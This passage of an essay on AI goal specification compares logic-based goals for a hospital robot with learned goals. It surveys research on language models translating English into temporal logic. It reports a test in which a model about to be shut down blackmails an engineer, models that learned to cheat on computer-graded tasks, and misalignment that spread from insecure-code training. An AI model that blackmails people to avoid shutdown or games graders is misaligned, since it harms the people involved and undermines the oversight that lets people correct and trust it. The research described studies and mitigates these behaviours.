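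Dalrymple is a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, in January 2026 he lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent. That estimate assumes no further progress on alignment, so it doesn't depend on anyone completing guaranteed safe AI.

### Translating instructions into formulas

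Hospital staff would normally state their goals in English, so something has to translate them into logic. A language model can do this well for simple planning goals. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, collected 90 goals from employees of their company, most of whom had never used PDDL. Half of the goals could not be expressed in the planning problem's vocabulary, and for those the correct response was to say so. Six models from 2025 answered 92 to 96 percent correctly.

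More than half of their mistakes were false positives, in which a model wrote a formula for a goal that the language couldn't express. Each model did this for two to four of the 45 inexpressible goals. If a nurse asked our robot to make a patient comfortable, which its language can't express, a translator might return "medicine at ward". The planner would then pursue that goal, which is clear but isn't what the nurse asked for.

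Models do much worse with linear temporal logic, which can express goals about a whole sequence of events. Like the BDI logics, it has "always" ($\Box$) and "until" ($\mathcal{U}$) operators. For example, $\Box\neg\textit{in}(\textit{isolation\_room})$ means the robot never enters the isolation room.

*End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models translate English into temporal logic. The researchers generated random formulas, turned them into English by fixed rules and had language models paraphrase the results, producing 5,900 pairs of sentences and formulas. They counted a translation as correct if it was logically equivalent to the original formula. With some examples in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 got 69 percent right, GPT-5.5 got 67 percent and DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 47 percent. Accuracy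 fell as the formulas grew larger and more deeply nested. Some formulas had nine levels of temporal operators, more than a user such as a nurse is likely to need.

But short formulas can be just as hard. In *SCP-NL2TL* (2026), GPT-5.2 was wrong 65 percent of the time on the group with the shallowest formulas and 50 percent of the time on each of the other two. The conditions in the shallow formulas were easy to identify, but there was more than one plausible way to arrange their few operators. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) also found that good models can usually pick out the conditions in a sentence. GPT-4.1-mini scored between 93 and 98 percent at this across seven data sets.

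The instruction "stay out of the ward until the nurse signs in" shows how an operator can go wrong. The natural translation is

$$\neg\textit{in}(\textit{ward})\ \mathcal{U}\ \textit{signed\_in}(\textit{nurse})$$

In this logic, "until" also requires the nurse to sign in eventually. If she is off sick, the formula is false even though the robot has stayed out of the ward. A planner that has to make the formula true would have a reason to sign in for her.

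Requirements for real systems vary greatly in how hard they are to translate into logic. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) reports a test of six models on 15 loosely worded requirements, with five attempts per model. The average success rate on the first attempt was about 75 percent. It was 100 percent for two of the requirements but 17 percent for another, which only a third of the models translated correctly even once in five attempts. Some requirements are so badly worded that no translator could be expected to get them right, such as this one from the tests for *LTLGuard* (2026): "a must always hold, but if is exceeds, it allow two timestamps to recover".

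Automatic checks miss most of these errors. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) describes a purpose-built translator that produced well-formed, satisfiable and non-trivial formulas 86 percent of the time. Only 28 percent of all its formulas had the intended meaning, so at least two thirds of those that passed the checks were wrong.

Bayat and colleagues have a better safeguard. Their program translates the formula back into English by fixed rules, and the user must confirm the translation before the system acts. She doesn't need to know logic, but she does need to notice when a word like "until" commits her to more than she meant.

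### How far learned motives carry over

Training doesn't require anyone to list every case, but the trainers have to hope that the model applies its lessons correctly to new ones. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues studied this in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), using tests in which an AI can reach its goal by unethical means. In one test, a model that is about to be shut down can blackmail the engineer responsible.

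Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI behaves well. This reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. When the example responses also included good ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3 percent. With more data, it fell to about 1 percent.

The researchers also trained a model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. This produced the same improvement as training on scenarios like the test, with a dataset about one twenty-eighth the size. The resulting model also did better in a broader audit, whereas training on scenarios like the test had not reduced misbehaviour on separate audits. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave),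 the misbehaviour rate rose to 19 percent.

A *dont-disturb* constraint that protects LaTeX files does not protect photographs, but training can change behaviour beyond what was practised. A model that practised giving advice became less likely to commit blackmail. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* reports a similar effect at OpenAI, where a small amount of training on traits such as honesty improved a model on 44 of 53 benchmarks.

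However, Lindsey reports that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would prevent a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

It is just as hard to predict how widely a model will apply a bad lesson. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* compares two experiments. Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it began giving dangerous advice on unrelated subjects. Richard Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on badly designed, computer-graded tasks. It learned to cheat on graded tasks but behaved normally elsewhere, unless a prompt made an ethical question look like a graded task. An engineer can tell from a formula which objects it covers, but nobody could have predicted from the training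 data how widely either model would misbehave.

### Whether the early worries were about symbolic AI

Some critics argue that early writers on AI risk were really worried about literal-minded symbolic programs, and that language models have made those worries obsolete. This argument has some merit. Loosemore made a related complaint about literal goals, and Weld and Etzioni's agent illustrates the problem well. A language model would probably know that someone who wants more disk space also wants to keep her thesis. The researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso, quoted in the publication Transformer, thinks that training on human text produces something that "understands human values fairly innately now".

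But many of the early arguments weren't about goals written in logic. Yudkowsky's smiley faces came from a trained neural network, Omohundro's chess robot maximised a utility function, and the EURISKO rule that took credit for other rules' discoveries exploited a numerical score. Qi's model shows that a system can also learn literal criteria through training. "The tests pass" is as literal as any STRIPS goal, and a model can learn to satisfy it without doing the task.

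A system may also infer what people want and still not do it. Kutasov and colleagues print the reasoning of a typical model that chose blackmail. The reasoning includes an acknowledgment that the plan could count as blackmail, followed by the conclusion that the model's primary directive was more important. The critics are right that modern systems are much better at inferring unstated wishes, but the early writers worried mostly about what a system would pursue.

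### Which error an explicit goal removes

An explicit goal removes only the learning error:

| Error | Planner that reads its goal from a formula | Agent that learns its goal |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Possible, but people can look for it in the formula | Possible, through the examples or the score |
| Modelling | Possible | Possible |
| Learning | Impossible, as long as the formula controls the planner | Possible |

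The planner is given the rule "no expired medicine on the counter" as a formula, so it can't mistakenly learn "no brown boxes" from examples. But learning errors can return if a neural network classifies medicine as expired or a language model writes the formula. Designs like GRACE put explicit rules around a learned agent, which are meant to limit what the agent can do if its goal is wrong.

How much it helps to write a goal in logic depends on the task. For moving boxes around a pharmacy, a designer can probably list most of what matters, and the robot has the advantage that it won't learn a different goal. But for "look after the patients on this ward", the designer would have to anticipate the patient who needs a blanket, the one who wants to be left alone and the one who says she is fine but isn't. A trained system might handle all three without specific instructions, but the hospital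 would have to watch it to find out.
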